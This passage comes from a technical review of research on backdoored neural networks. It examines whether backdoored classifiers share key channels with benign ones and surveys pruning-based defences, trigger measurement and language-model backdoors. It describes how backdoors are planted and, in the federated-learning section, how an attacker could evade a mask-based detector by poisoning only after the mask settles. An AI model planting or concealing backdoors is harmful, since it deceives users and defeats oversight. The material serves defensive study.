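The interpretation depends on what "similarity" means, which the paper does not define. If the published figures measure containment, 58 per cent of ResNet-18's key channels would survive, nearly twice the chance level. If they are Jaccard indices, containment would be 74 per cent for ResNet-18 and 87 per cent for VGG-16.

Agreement is the most likely meaning. You et al., whose method the study follows, compare masks by their Hamming distance, and Yin et al. use the same distance later in their paper to compare clients. Dividing this distance by the number of channels and subtracting the result from 1 gives the agreement. The ResNet-18 figure is also within 0.25 points of the chance agreement, which would be a coincidence under either of the other definitions. Neither argument is proof, but checking the masks themselves would show which definition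 is correct.

### How layers create overlap

Treating all channels as equally likely to survive is too simple when the mask comes from ranking channels across the whole network. Suppose each network has two layers of equal size. In both networks, the first layer keeps 90 per cent of its channels and the second keeps 10 per cent, so p = 0.5 overall. Within each layer, the channels each network keeps are chosen at random.

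In the first layer, both masks keep a channel with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both remove it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree on 82 per cent of channels. Agreement in the second layer is also 82 per cent, with the two probabilities exchanged, and containment across the whole network is 82 per cent. The simple formula gives an expected value of 50 per cent for both agreement and containment, so we would conclude that the two networks share more channels than chance would produce, even though the masks were chosen independently.

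The remedy is to calculate chance separately for each layer. If a layer has n channels, of which the benign mask keeps k and the backdoored mask keeps m, random choice within the layer gives km/n shared channels on average. The chance containment for the network is then

C₀ = Σ(km/n) / Σk,

where both sums run over the layers. When the two masks keep the same number of channels in each layer, this figure is never lower than 1 − p, and it equals 1 − p only if every layer keeps the same share.

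Network slimming produces very uneven layers in VGG-16, because Liu, Li and colleagues apply one threshold to the whole network. Liu, Sun and colleagues published the average number of channels that each layer of a VGG-16 kept after they had removed 60 per cent of the total. From their counts we can work out how many channels two such masks would share if they chose at random within each layer:

| Layers | Channels | Kept | Shared by chance |
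|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 39 | 24 |
| 2 to 4 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| 5 to 7 | 768 | 732 | 699 |
| 8 | 512 | 217 | 92 |
| 9 to 13 | 2,560 | 382 | 63 |
| Total (rounded) | 4,224 | 1,689 | 1,197 |

The two masks would share 71 per cent of their key channels and agree at 77 per cent of all positions. If we ignored the layers, we would expect these figures to be 40 and 52 per cent. Nearly all of the overlap comes from layers 2 to 7, where almost every channel survives, so the masks can hardly differ.

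The 2021 result for VGG-16 is for p = 0.7, one step beyond these counts. The overlap expected by chance at that level depends on which layers the additional cuts fall on. If every layer lost a further quarter of its remaining channels, chance agreement would be 72 per cent and chance containment 53 per cent. If all the cuts fell on layers 8 to 13, these figures would be 90 and 83 per cent. The reported agreement of 77.37 per cent, or 62 per cent containment, is between the two. The distribution of cuts across layers could therefore account for all of the overlap in VGG-16.

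They could also explain why the agreement is so much lower in ResNet-18. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that slimming removes channels almost evenly across residual networks. When they cut a 164-layer residual network to about 30 per cent of its channels, the first of its three stages kept 27 per cent and the last kept 30. With such even shares, differences between layers add almost nothing to the overlap, and random choice within layers gives an agreement close to the 58 per cent that the 2021 study found in ResNet-18. So the high figure for VGG-16 and the low one for ResNet-18 are both compatible with the assumption that, within a layer, the channels selected in the backdoored network are unrelated to those selected in the benign one.

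This is only a possible explanation, because the layer counts come from other training runs. Liu, Sun and colleagues pruned networks that had been fully trained with the slimming penalty, whereas the 2021 masks come from early in training, possibly without the penalty. Without it, the scales could be distributed quite differently across the layers. ResNet-18 is also much shallower and wider than the 164-layer residual network.

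If the backdoored VGG-16 keeps nearly all the channels of layers 2 to 7, as a benign one does, then backdoor training has preserved something important, which is the number of channels each layer needs. But VGG-16 networks from separate training runs have nearly the same layer sizes after pruning, so a backdoored network could have them too without relying on any of the same neurons. The claim is about particular neurons, so the only way to test it is to compare which ones the two models keep within a layer.

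A researcher with the two masks can run this test without training anything:

1. Count the channels that each mask keeps in each layer.
2. Shuffle the ones and zeros of the backdoored mask within every layer, so that the counts stay the same, and calculate its containment.
3. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times to get the range of values that chance produces.
4. Compare the true containment with this range, for the whole network and for each layer.

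The results for single layers matter because a layer that keeps all its channels in both networks has a containment of 100 per cent regardless of training, which makes it uninformative. In the slimmed VGG-16, the most informative layer is layer 8, which keeps 217 of its 512 channels and so would have a containment of 42 per cent by chance. If its actual containment were 80 per cent, the two networks would clearly tend to keep the same channels.

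### Are the top channels safer?

Yin and colleagues' second piece of evidence is in their appendix, where curves show that the backdoored ticket contains a growing share of the benign network's remaining channels as the benign pruning rate goes up. If rank reflects importance, the most important neurons are the most likely to stay key.

If channels were chosen at random without regard to layer, the curve would be flat, because a random ticket with p = 0.3 contains 70 per cent of any group of channels, whether they rank high or low. A rising curve therefore looks like good evidence that the same channels are important in both networks.

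Uneven layers make the curve rise as well. As the benign pruning rate goes up, the surviving channels are increasingly found in the layers that lose almost nothing, and the backdoored ticket keeps almost everything in those layers too. Liu, Sun and colleagues published the share of channels that VGG-16 keeps in each of its five stages (groups of layers that work at the same image resolution) at pruning rates from 10 to 60 per cent. If two networks had these shares and chose at random within each stage, the curves would be as follows:

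| Benign channels removed (%) | Found in a backdoored ticket with p = 0.3 (%) | Found in a backdoored ticket with p = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 50 |
| 10 | 71 | 52 |
| 20 | 72 | 54 |
| 30 | 74 | 56 |
| 40 | 76 | 60 |
| 50 | 79 | 65 |
| 60 | 83 | 73 |

The curves are therefore evidence only to the extent that they run above the line predicted from the layers, which the 2021 study does not plot. Their slope alone is not enough. A clear rise would be more persuasive for ResNet-18, where the layers probably matter less, but it would be hard to reconcile with a chance-level overlap at p = 0.7.

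Even a rise beyond the effect of the layers could come from ordinary variation between training runs. Every channel's scale differs a little from one run to the next, and a small change can push a channel below the cut-off only if it was just above it. The top channels would then be more likely to stay above the cut-off after any disturbance of training, and a benign network trained on slightly different pictures would show a similar curve.

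### From shared masks to clean accuracy

Yin and colleagues attribute the backdoored network's accuracy on clean data to the key neurons it shares with the benign network. But they measured that accuracy after retraining on benign data, and retraining can restore accuracy regardless of which channels remain.

If ResNet-18's two masks overlap no more than random ones, shared key neurons cannot explain why a backdoored ResNet-18 classifies clean pictures well. In that case, either a network can get the same accuracy from different channels, or the masks do not identify the channels that accuracy depends on. Either possibility also weakens the inference that shared key neurons explain VGG-16's clean accuracy, even though the overlap there is high.

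The overlap also has no suitable benign baseline, because the only benign comparison on the complete datasets was an exact rerun. A containment of 62 per cent means that 38 per cent of VGG-16's key channels changed, but a control run with other harmless pictures might have changed just as many. Even within one benign training run, the early-bird stopping rule allows about a sixth of the key channels to change from one epoch to the next at p = 0.7.

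### Using the difference to catch attackers

Yin and colleagues also use the mask comparison in a defence for federated learning. The server compares the clients' tickets by Hamming distance and treats a client as suspect if its ticket is unusually far from the others. The defence can work only if a backdoor changes the mask more than ordinary differences between honest clients' data do.

This can be true at the same time as the claim about key neurons. As an invented example, suppose that honest clients' masks agree at 85 per cent of positions when p = 0.7, and that a backdoored client's mask agrees with theirs at 77 per cent. The containment is then 75 per cent among honest clients and 62 per cent for the attacker. Most of the key channels survive the backdoor, but it still changes the mask enough for the server to pick out the attacker.

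The detection experiment is better designed than the comparison on complete datasets in one respect, because its honest clients have different data and so provide the benign baseline that the comparison lacks. It also needs no correction for chance agreement, because the server only looks for clients that differ from the rest. All the masks have the same pruning rate and presumably similar layer sizes, so the layers raise the agreement between any two clients by about the same amount.

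If the defence works, it is evidence that backdoor training moves some key channels that ordinary variation in the data would not have moved. That counts against the strongest form of the key-neuron claim, that the backdoor uses only spare capacity and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. We still would not know whether the channels that moved were important for accuracy, since those nearest the cut-off move most easily.

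An honest client whose pictures are unusual, for example because nearly all of them belong to two classes, may also rank its channels differently, so a distant mask does not prove an attack. An attacker who knows about the defence could try to evade it. Since the masks settle early, the attacker could train on clean data until the ticket is drawn and only then add the poisoned pictures. The server would receive a mask produced by clean training, along with weights that contain a backdoor.

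### What a replication would need

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the mask comparison since 2021. The nearest later work is *Quarantine*, in which Chen, Zhang and colleagues used the same two types of network and the same two datasets to show that a backdoor can outlast clean accuracy under pruning. They tracked both behaviours as they pruned a backdoored network, but did not measure how many key channels it shares with its benign counterpart.

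Their result is another reason for caution about masks. If the trigger's features survive pruning especially well, a backdoored ticket may keep some channels that serve the trigger. At a fixed pruning rate, each of these displaces another channel, possibly one that is key in the benign network. The overlap would then fall even if clean accuracy still depended on exactly the same channels, because a channel can drop below the cut-off without becoming less useful.

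A replication could be small, because VGG-16 and ResNet-18 train quickly on CIFAR-10 and the control runs for a fair comparison multiply the compute by less than ten for each set of starting weights. The most useful things to publish are the masks and the scales they were made from. A VGG-16 mask has 4,224 ones and zeros, or 528 bytes, and with the masks anyone could calculate the agreement, the containment and the chance level for every layer.

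## Separating units that serve accuracy from units that serve the trigger

A pruning mask of a backdoored network does not distinguish channels that help classify ordinary pictures from channels that help recognise the trigger. To separate the two roles, a researcher can remove one unit at a time and measure the effect separately on clean pictures and on pictures with the trigger.

### Two loss changes for each filter

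Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, define the test in terms of loss instead of accuracy. For one picture, the usual loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the network gives to the desired label. A confident right answer has a loss near 0, and a confident wrong answer has a large one. The clean loss change of filter j in layer i is

CLC(i, j) = E[ L(F(x; θ | θᵢⱼ = 0), y) ] − E[ L(F(x; θ), y) ],

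and its backdoor loss change is

BLC(i, j) = E[ L(F(δ(x); θ | θᵢⱼ = 0), S(y)) ] − E[ L(F(δ(x); θ), S(y)) ].

F is the network with weights θ, and θᵢⱼ = 0 means the experimenter has set the filter's weights to zero. E is the average over test pictures x with correct labels y. δ(x) is x with the trigger added, and S(y) is the label the attacker wants. A positive CLC means the filter helps with ordinary pictures, and a positive BLC means it helps the attacker.

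The two numbers sort filters into four classes. Take an invented network with a clean loss of 0.30 and a backdoor loss of 0.02, and ignore changes below 0.05:

| Filter | Responds to | Clean loss without it | CLC | Backdoor loss without it | BLC | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fur | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 | Clean |
| B | The trigger's pattern | 0.31 | 0.01 | 1.52 | 1.50 | Trigger |
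| C | Sharp corners | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.80 | Hybrid |
| D | Blue sky, like another filter | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Redundant |

Removing filter B lowers the typical probability of the attacker's label from 98 to 22 per cent and hardly changes the answers on ordinary pictures. Removing filter C harms both tasks, because trucks and the trigger both have sharp corners.

The loss can rise without any change in accuracy, so a filter with a positive CLC is not necessarily a key unit. Duplicate filters and batch normalisation also complicate this test, as they do ordinary ablation.

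### Hybrid filters

Many backdoor defences assume that each filter serves either the clean task or the trigger. Li and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 networks with six kinds of backdoor, plotting the changes in clean loss and backdoor loss for filters in shallow and deep layers. Both changes were positive for some filters, so removing them would harm both clean classification and the attack.

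This counts against a complete separation, but the scatter plots do not show how large the overlap is, because they give no counts and their dividing lines are at zero. Removing a filter that does almost nothing still changes both losses slightly. If the signs of those changes were random, a quarter of such filters would land in the hybrid quadrant. Li and colleagues propose sorting filters with thresholds above zero, and counting the hybrids at several thresholds would show how many have a substantial effect on both tasks.

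Li and colleagues explain hybrid filters by assuming that some weights within each filter serve the clean task and others serve the trigger, but they do not test this assumption. A 3 × 3 filter in a layer with 512 input channels has 4,608 weights, so such a split is possible. The same weights could also serve both tasks. An edge detector in the first layer helps to outline both a truck and a square patch, and Li and colleagues name the first convolutional layer as a place where hybrid filters contain clean weights that accuracy depends on.

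A hybrid filter complicates the key-neuron claim but does not refute it. If the filter is also key in the benign network, it has survived backdoor training as the claim predicts, but it now also serves the trigger. An attacker can increase this overlap by training the backdoor to rely on the same units as the clean task.

### Larger norms than clean importance predicts

Networks usually train with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights unless they reduce the loss. Filters that matter more should therefore have larger norms. Li and colleagues write this relation as a function C that gives the clean loss change for a filter of a given norm. If only part of a filter serves the clean task, then

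CLC = C(‖θ_clean‖) ≤ C(‖θ‖),

where θ_clean is that part and θ is the whole filter. For example, suppose that the clean weights of a filter have an L2 norm of 1 and its trigger weights have a norm of 1.25. The whole filter then has a norm of about 1.6, but it matters to clean accuracy only as much as an ordinary filter of norm 1.

The measurements on the six backdoors fit this pattern. Most trigger filters had larger norms than clean filters with the same change in clean loss. Ranking filters by norm would therefore overstate how much the trigger filters contribute to accuracy.

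Li and colleagues also used the mismatch to detect backdoors. They ranked a network's filters by norm and by the size of the change in clean loss, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Then they trained the network to do worse on clean pictures while penalising large weights, and calculated the correlation again. In a benign network, the clean weights should shrink at similar rates and preserve the ranking, whereas in a backdoored network the trigger weights should stay large. They classed a network as backdoored if the correlation fell to a fifth or less of its original value. The detection rate averaged 98 per cent over the six attacks.

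It is less clear that trigger filters would rank too high in the masks of Yin and colleagues. Li and colleagues found the mismatch less obvious in networks that had weak weight penalties or had not finished training, and early-bird masks come from early in training. Those masks are also almost certainly based on each channel's batch-normalisation scale instead of its filter norm. Two of the more advanced attacks that Li and colleagues tested can produce trigger filters with small norms.

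### Removing the trigger's units

If removing a network's trigger units can leave its accuracy intact, those units were not decisive for accuracy. Defences that prune backdoored networks have tested this many times. Fine-pruning, the 2018 method of Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, removes the channels of the last convolutional layer that are least active on clean images, then fine-tunes the network. Wu and Wang's adversarial neuron pruning covers all layers and uses no fine-tuning.

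Wu and Wang's method relies on trigger units being nearly inactive on clean pictures. A small increase in such a unit's weights or bias can activate it, and the network then gives the attacker's label without any trigger. When they changed the units of backdoored networks to cause as many errors as possible, most of the wrong answers were the attacker's class. A benign network made fewer errors under changes of the same size, and those errors were not concentrated in that class.

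To find the units responsible, Wu and Wang give each unit a mask value m between 0 and 1 and minimise

α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b).

Here w and b are the weights and biases, ⊙ multiplies each unit's parameters by that unit's factor, and L is the loss on clean pictures. The maximum is over changes δ and ξ of at most 0.4 in either direction. The first term favours masks that keep the loss low, and the second favours masks that keep it low even under the worst of these changes. With α = 0.2, the second term has four times the weight of the first. In networks with batch normalisation, Wu and Wang change the normalisation layer's scale and shift instead, because normalisation would cancel a change to the weights. After 2,000 steps they remove every unit with a mask value below 0.2. The procedure needs only 500 clean pictures and no knowledge of the trigger.

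They tested both methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with five runs for each attack. "Before" is the backdoored network, and ANP is adversarial neuron pruning:

| Trigger | Clean accuracy before (%) | After fine-pruning (%) | After ANP (%) | Attack success before (%) | After fine-pruning (%) | After ANP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 93.73 | 92.18 | 90.20 | 99.97 | 5.34 | 0.45 |
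| Pattern blended over the picture | 94.82 | 92.40 | 93.44 | 100.00 | 65.39 | 0.46 |
| Different for each picture, one target class | 93.89 | 91.57 | 92.62 | 98.49 | 20.73 | 0.88 |
| Different for each picture, several target classes | 94.10 | 92.28 | 92.79 | 92.88 | 32.36 | 0.86 |
| Trigger on correctly labelled pictures | 93.78 | 91.91 | 92.67 | 99.94 | 3.40 | 3.98 |
| Wave-shaped stripes | 93.64 | 91.64 | 93.40 | 94.26 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

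The results for adversarial neuron pruning are better evidence about key units, because fine-tuning can hide the damage from removal. For the blended pattern, the method removed 233 of the network's 4,810 units and clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, so those units together were not decisive for overall accuracy. Clean accuracy fell most for the small patch, which is closest to the triggers of Yin and colleagues. The loss was 3.5 points, or 353 test pictures, so some of the units removed in that case probably helped the network classify clean pictures.

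Fine-pruning is weaker evidence, partly because its results vary widely between studies. Wu and Wang found that it lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points. Li and colleagues, who also used a ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and a similar number of clean pictures, found a loss of 11 points, from 92.43 to 81.45 per cent, in a network with a patch trigger. Attack success fell from 100 to 25.31 per cent. The studies may differ because of how much was removed and how the network was trained afterwards. They agree better on adversarial neuron pruning, which Li and colleagues found lowered accuracy to 90.27 per cent and attack success to 1.12 per cent.

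Removing far fewer units can be enough. Li and colleagues designed a method that removes filters with large norms and little effect on clean loss, while protecting filters that matter for accuracy. It removed 30 filters from each ResNet-18, fewer than 1 per cent. Across ten attacks, clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, and attack success fell below 4 per cent for eight of them.

The separation was much less clean when the training data contained few poisoned pictures. Li and colleagues varied the number for a patch trigger and removed 30 filters each time:

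| Poisoned pictures | Clean accuracy before (%) | After (%) | Attack success before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 92.35 | 85.76 | 99.05 | 10.40 |
| 500 | 92.47 | 88.29 | 98.93 | 3.26 |
| 2,500 | 92.60 | 92.15 | 100.00 | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | 92.43 | 92.11 | 100.00 | 0.47 |

They suggest that trigger neurons overlap more with clean ones when few pictures are poisoned. The method may instead choose worse filters in that case, which would lower accuracy without any greater overlap. Yin and colleagues poisoned 2,500 pictures, so their setting resembles the one in which separation worked well.

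### What preserved accuracy leaves open

Both pruning methods choose units so as to protect clean accuracy, so their success shows that the trigger needs at least some units that accuracy does not need, but the trigger may use key units as well. For example, the network might recognise the trigger in two steps, with an edge detector in an early layer, which ordinary pictures also need, feeding a later filter that responds only to the trigger. Removing the later filter would stop the attack without lowering accuracy, but the edge detector would stay in the network even though the backdoor had depended on it too.

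The choice of layer matters for the same reason. In a small digit classifier, Wu and Wang reduced attack success to 0.43 per cent by removing two units from the second layer, and accuracy was still 99.04 per cent. In the fully connected layer, removing 150 units left attack success at 4.42 per cent and lowered accuracy to 92.48 per cent. A researcher who examined only the fully connected layer would have concluded that the two tasks were hard to separate.

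Preserved accuracy also does not identify the units that provide it. These experiments do not compare the backdoored network with a benign twin, so they support the claim that enough units remain separate from the backdoor to maintain clean accuracy, but they do not show that those units are the original key neurons.

### Backdoors planted in known units

When a network learns a backdoor in the ordinary way, nobody knows beforehand which units will carry it. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the units themselves. They took a benign network, ranked the units in each layer by their estimated contribution on clean pictures of the attacker's target class, and divided the ranking into slices. With 5 per cent slices, for example, the first contained the top 5 per cent of each layer, the second contained the next 5 per cent, and so on down to the least important units. They also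 used slices of 10 per cent, 20 per cent, and just one or two units per layer.

For three of the four attacks, they trained only the chosen slice and the final classification layer on poisoned pictures and kept all other weights fixed. For the fourth, they trained the slice as a separate small network, put it back, and cut its connections to the rest. They then tested each network by disabling the slice, and kept the network for their database only if attack success dropped by more than 50 points. Of 2,640 attempts with four architectures and three datasets, 1,654 passed.

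In the networks that passed, disabling the infected units lowered attack success by 88.79 points and clean accuracy by 10.07 points on average. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these units are mainly responsible for the backdoor and have only a minor effect on clean predictions. But the selection rule guaranteed a large effect on the attack, and a loss of 10 points is hardly minor for a question about key units. The average also hides large differences. On CIFAR-10, the results depended strongly on how many units carried the backdoor. Simple averages over the four architectures are:

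| Units removed | Measure | One or two per layer | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the infected units | Clean accuracy lost (points) | 0.0 | 13.4 | 24.2 | 45.8 |
| Exactly the infected units | Attack success lost (points) | 95.3 | 83.9 | 90.9 | 94.8 |
| Same number, chosen by adversarial neuron pruning | Clean accuracy lost (points) | 9.4 | 4.8 | 15.0 | 35.1 |
| Same number, chosen by adversarial neuron pruning | Attack success lost (points) | 80.3 | 92.9 | 89.1 | 78.2 |

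With one or two infected units per layer, the backdoor and clean accuracy were almost perfectly separable. With more infected units per layer, removing them damaged both, so as a group they behaved like a hybrid unit, one that serves both. Part of the damage may come from the number of units removed, since trained networks can fail after losing a random tenth of their units. Removing the same number of uninfected units from the same layers would distinguish this effect from damage specific to the infected units.

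In the 5 per cent column, adversarial neuron pruning missed some of the infected units and selected some uninfected ones. Surprisingly, removing the units it selected still damaged the attack more, and clean accuracy less, than removing exactly the infected units. This suggests that a backdoor can also depend on units that backdoor training never changed. "Trigger unit" can therefore mean either a unit that the attack altered or a unit that the attack needs.

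Xiao and colleagues mainly use the database to test how well six methods find the infected units. They score each method by

score = |S| × Σ rᵢ / |S ∪ T|,

where S is the set of infected units and T is the set that the method reports. The sum runs over the infected units that the method found, and rᵢ is each one's share of the backdoor response, so all the shares in S add up to 1. If a method reports 10 units and finds 4 of 10 infected ones with equal shares, its score is 10 × 0.4/16, or 25 per cent. With equal shares the score is the Jaccard index.

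On CIFAR-10 the six methods averaged 17.64 per cent. The table compares four of them with random choice, which would score r/(2 − r) on average if a share r of each layer carries the backdoor:

| Method | One or two per layer (%) | 5% infected (%) | 10% infected (%) | 20% infected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 81.8 | 39.1 | 27.5 | 18.8 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 34.3 | 39.1 | 36.7 | 34.2 |
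| Lowest contribution on clean pictures | 4.6 | 11.4 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| Lowest activity on clean pictures, as in fine-pruning | 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Random choice, calculated | Close to 0 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 11.1 |

Channel Lipschitz pruning uses only the weights to calculate how strongly a channel's output can change when its input changes. Its success with small slices fits the observation that trigger filters have unusually large weights. The fine-pruning score is low partly because the method is applied only to the last hidden layer, so it cannot find infected units in other layers.

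The third row is the most relevant to key neurons. It gives the results for a rule that assumes the trigger uses units with little importance for clean pictures. The rule does better than chance but misses most of the infected units. This low score is unsurprising, because Xiao and colleagues deliberately spread the backdoors over important and unimportant units. Still, it means that a backdoor can use units that are important for clean classification.

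The paper breaks these scores down by the number of infected units and by architecture, but not by how important the units were before infection. A breakdown by importance would be especially useful because choosing units from the top of the ranking forces the backdoor into units that the target class relied on. It would show whether those units kept their original function, lost it to other units, or served both functions at once. Even so, the result would show what is possible when an attacker restricts training to certain units, whereas in Yin and colleagues' experiment every unit could change from the start.

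### The last weights to survive pruning

In *Quarantine* (2022), Chen and colleagues removed as much of a network as possible and examined what was left, rather than looking for units to remove. They trained the network on poisoned data and pruned it with the lottery-ticket cycle of Frankle and Carbin, removing 20 per cent of the remaining weights in each round. Reaching 99.97 per cent removal takes about 37 rounds. At the pruning level they wanted to examine, they kept the trained weights instead of resetting them.

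Chen and colleagues pruned backdoored networks and found that clean accuracy and attack success both stayed close to those of the full network until about 90 per cent of the weights had been removed. When more than 99 per cent were removed, clean accuracy fell much more than attack success. In a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with a coloured patch as the trigger, one subnetwork had an attack success rate of 94.49 per cent but a clean accuracy of only 11.38 per cent. Chen and colleagues call such a subnetwork a winning Trojan ticket.

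They find it with a number they call the Trojan score. Let m ⊙ θ be the pruned network and m ⊙ θ⁽ᵏ⁾ the same network after k more training steps on the poisoned data, with k = 10. The score is

S = e_sup(m ⊙ θ, m ⊙ θ⁽ᵏ⁾) − [ E(m ⊙ θ) + E(m ⊙ θ⁽ᵏ⁾) ] / 2,

where E is the training error and e_sup is the highest error of any mixture of the two sets of weights. This is the same barrier that researchers use to test whether two networks are linearly connected. If the errors are 88 and 60 per cent and the worst mixture has an error of 90 per cent, the score is 90 − 74 = 16 points. The pure networks count as mixtures too, so the score is always at least half the difference between their errors. It can therefore be high merely because ten steps of training change the error a lot. In the networks that Chen and colleagues tested, it peaked at the subnetwork where the backdoor had outlasted clean accuracy.

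The subnetwork's attack success rate of 94.49 per cent and clean accuracy of 11.38 per cent could simply mean that it is broken and gives the attacker's label to almost every picture, with or without the trigger. A network that did this for every picture would have an attack success rate of 100 per cent and a clean accuracy of 10 per cent. Ruling this out requires knowing the share of clean pictures that the subnetwork assigns to the attacker's class. Other results in the study make this explanation less likely. Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the subnetwork give the attacker's label. If it gave that label to everything, no change would be necessary, but the search found a trigger with a total size of 29.8, compared with 78.7 for the full network. The trigger recovered from the subnetwork also worked much better as an attack, with a success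 rate of 99.6 per cent, against 48.0 per cent for the one recovered from the full network.

There are plausible reasons why the last surviving weights serve the trigger. The trigger is the same pattern in the same corner every time and always leads to one answer, so a few connections from that corner to the output may be enough, whereas separating cats from dogs in every pose requires many more. A 20-layer residual network of the usual width has about 270,000 weights, so removing 99.97 per cent leaves only about 80, or four per layer. If trigger weights are also unusually large, as the filter norms in Li and colleagues' networks suggest, pruning by magnitude will remove them last.

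At this extreme, attack success fell after the ten extra training steps, even though the training data still contained the trigger. Only 1 per cent of the training pictures were poisoned, so those steps mostly push the few remaining weights towards the clean task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern of connections encodes most of the backdoor, but the drop after so little training suggests that the weights' exact values matter as well.

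We cannot apply this result directly to channel masks. A weight mask can keep a handful of the 4,608 weights in a hybrid filter and drop the rest, so it can separate the weights that serve the trigger from those that don't. A channel mask has to keep or remove the whole filter. The pruning rates aren't comparable either, because if every filter of that size kept a single weight, pruning would have removed 99.98 per cent of the weights and none of the channels. Weight pruning could therefore leave a channel with only its trigger weights, while a channel mask could remove the same channel because its average importance was low. The trigger also outlasted clean accuracy only at removal rates far above those of Yin and colleagues, so the study gives little reason to think that trigger channels make up most of a mask at p = 0.7.

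### Measuring the response to the trigger

Removal shows whether a network needs a unit, but not what the unit responds to. For that, researchers compare the unit's output on the same picture with and without the trigger. The difference is the trigger-activated change:

TAC(x) = f(x + δ) − f(x),

where f is the unit's output and δ is the trigger. The average over many pictures gives one number per unit. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, treat it as the reference measure of a unit's part in the attack, and report that the units other defences select often disagree with it.

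A large trigger-activated change does not prove that the attack depends on the unit. If a unit's output rises from 0.1 to 3.1 when the trigger appears but its outgoing weights are close to zero, its trigger-activated change is 3 and its backdoor loss change is about 0. Trigger-activated change is most useful alongside removal, because it can reveal duplicate trigger units that removing one unit at a time misses.

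Defenders normally cannot calculate the change because they do not have the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues therefore estimate it in the last hidden layer, from clean pictures alone. For each class k, they look for the smallest shift s that, when added to the layer's outputs, makes the network assign every clean picture to class k:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (s + x̂) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every picture,

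where x̂ is the layer's output for the picture and w_k and w_j are the final weights for the two classes. For example, take two units and two classes with w_k − w_j = (3, 4), and suppose that the picture hardest to move has a value of −10 for (w_k − w_j) · x̂. The smallest sufficient shift is (1.2, 1.6), which has a length of 2.

A backdoor makes it easy to move the network's prediction to the attacker's class, so the shift for that class should be unusually short. Iwahana and colleagues use this shortness to identify the attacker's class. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the shift for that class correlated strongly, across units, with the true trigger-activated changes. They then fine-tuned the network to give the correct answer even with the shift added.

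A researcher who tests the key-neuron claim has planted the backdoor and knows the trigger, so they can measure the trigger-activated change directly in every layer of both the backdoored and the benign network. The benign network provides a baseline, because a bright square will excite edge detectors in any network. Only the extra response in the backdoored network is evidence that training on the trigger has changed the unit.

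### Sorting the key units of a matched pair

Two-way removal can test the claim most directly when the researcher has a benign network and a backdoored one with corresponding units. Suppose that removing any one of 200 units from the benign network causes a substantial loss of clean accuracy. The researcher removes the corresponding units from the backdoored network one at a time, and records the effects on clean accuracy and on attack success. The result might look like this invented example:

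| Class in the backdoored network | Number of the 200 benign key units | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 140 | Still key, with no measurable part in the attack |
| Hybrid | 30 | Still key, and the attack needs them too |
| Trigger | 5 | No longer key for accuracy, but the attack needs them |
| Redundant | 25 | No longer decisive for either task |

Here 170 of the 200 units (85 per cent) are still key for clean accuracy. If the figure is 86 per cent in a control network trained on other clean pictures, the backdoor has barely changed which units are key, although 30 of them now also serve the attack.

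The 25 redundant units should be checked again, because they may still perform their original function and only have gained a duplicate. The 30 hybrids could be units that learned to detect the trigger, or general-purpose filters that process every image. Xiao and colleagues found that disabling all the uninfected units also lowered attack success, by an average of 71 points on a traffic-sign dataset with three of the attacks. They attribute this to the network losing its general ability to recognise images. A hybrid unit that responds the same way to the trigger in both networks is therefore more likely to be a general-purpose filter than a unit that backdoor training has repurposed.

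## Testing the claim in language models

The key-neuron claim is about image classifiers, but it can also be tested in language models by checking whether a model's general ability still depends on the same units after an attacker adds a backdoor. Recent studies have looked for the units that general ability depends on and for the units that a backdoor uses, but rarely in the same models.

### Units, scores and backdoors

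A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer adds to those numbers. The units in a layer are attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and feed-forward neurons, which then process each position separately. A typical model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. A head has over a million weights and a feed-forward neuron has about 12,000, so a head has far more capacity to perform several functions at once.

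For language models, several benchmark scores replace test accuracy. MMLU tests academic subjects with multiple-choice questions, GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and MT-Bench rates conversation from 1 to 10. An attention head may be key for one benchmark and irrelevant to another, so researchers have to test the claim on each one separately.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. It is e raised to the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

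Attackers often start from a trained model and either fine-tune it on poisoned examples or edit its weights directly. The backdoored model's units keep the same numbering as those in the clean original, so they are easy to compare. But as with image classifiers, a high overlap in key neurons would be weaker evidence after fine-tuning than after training from scratch.

### Models that fail without a few units

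*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling as few as three neurons can make a language model collapse. Disabling three neurons in Gemma-7B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹. A model that guessed evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 256,000. The damaged model does far worse than that because it gives almost no probability to the right token. This suggests that losing the three neurons pushes later calculations far outside their normal range. The study covers 21 models, one of them with 72 billion parameters, and the damaged models also failed at other tasks.

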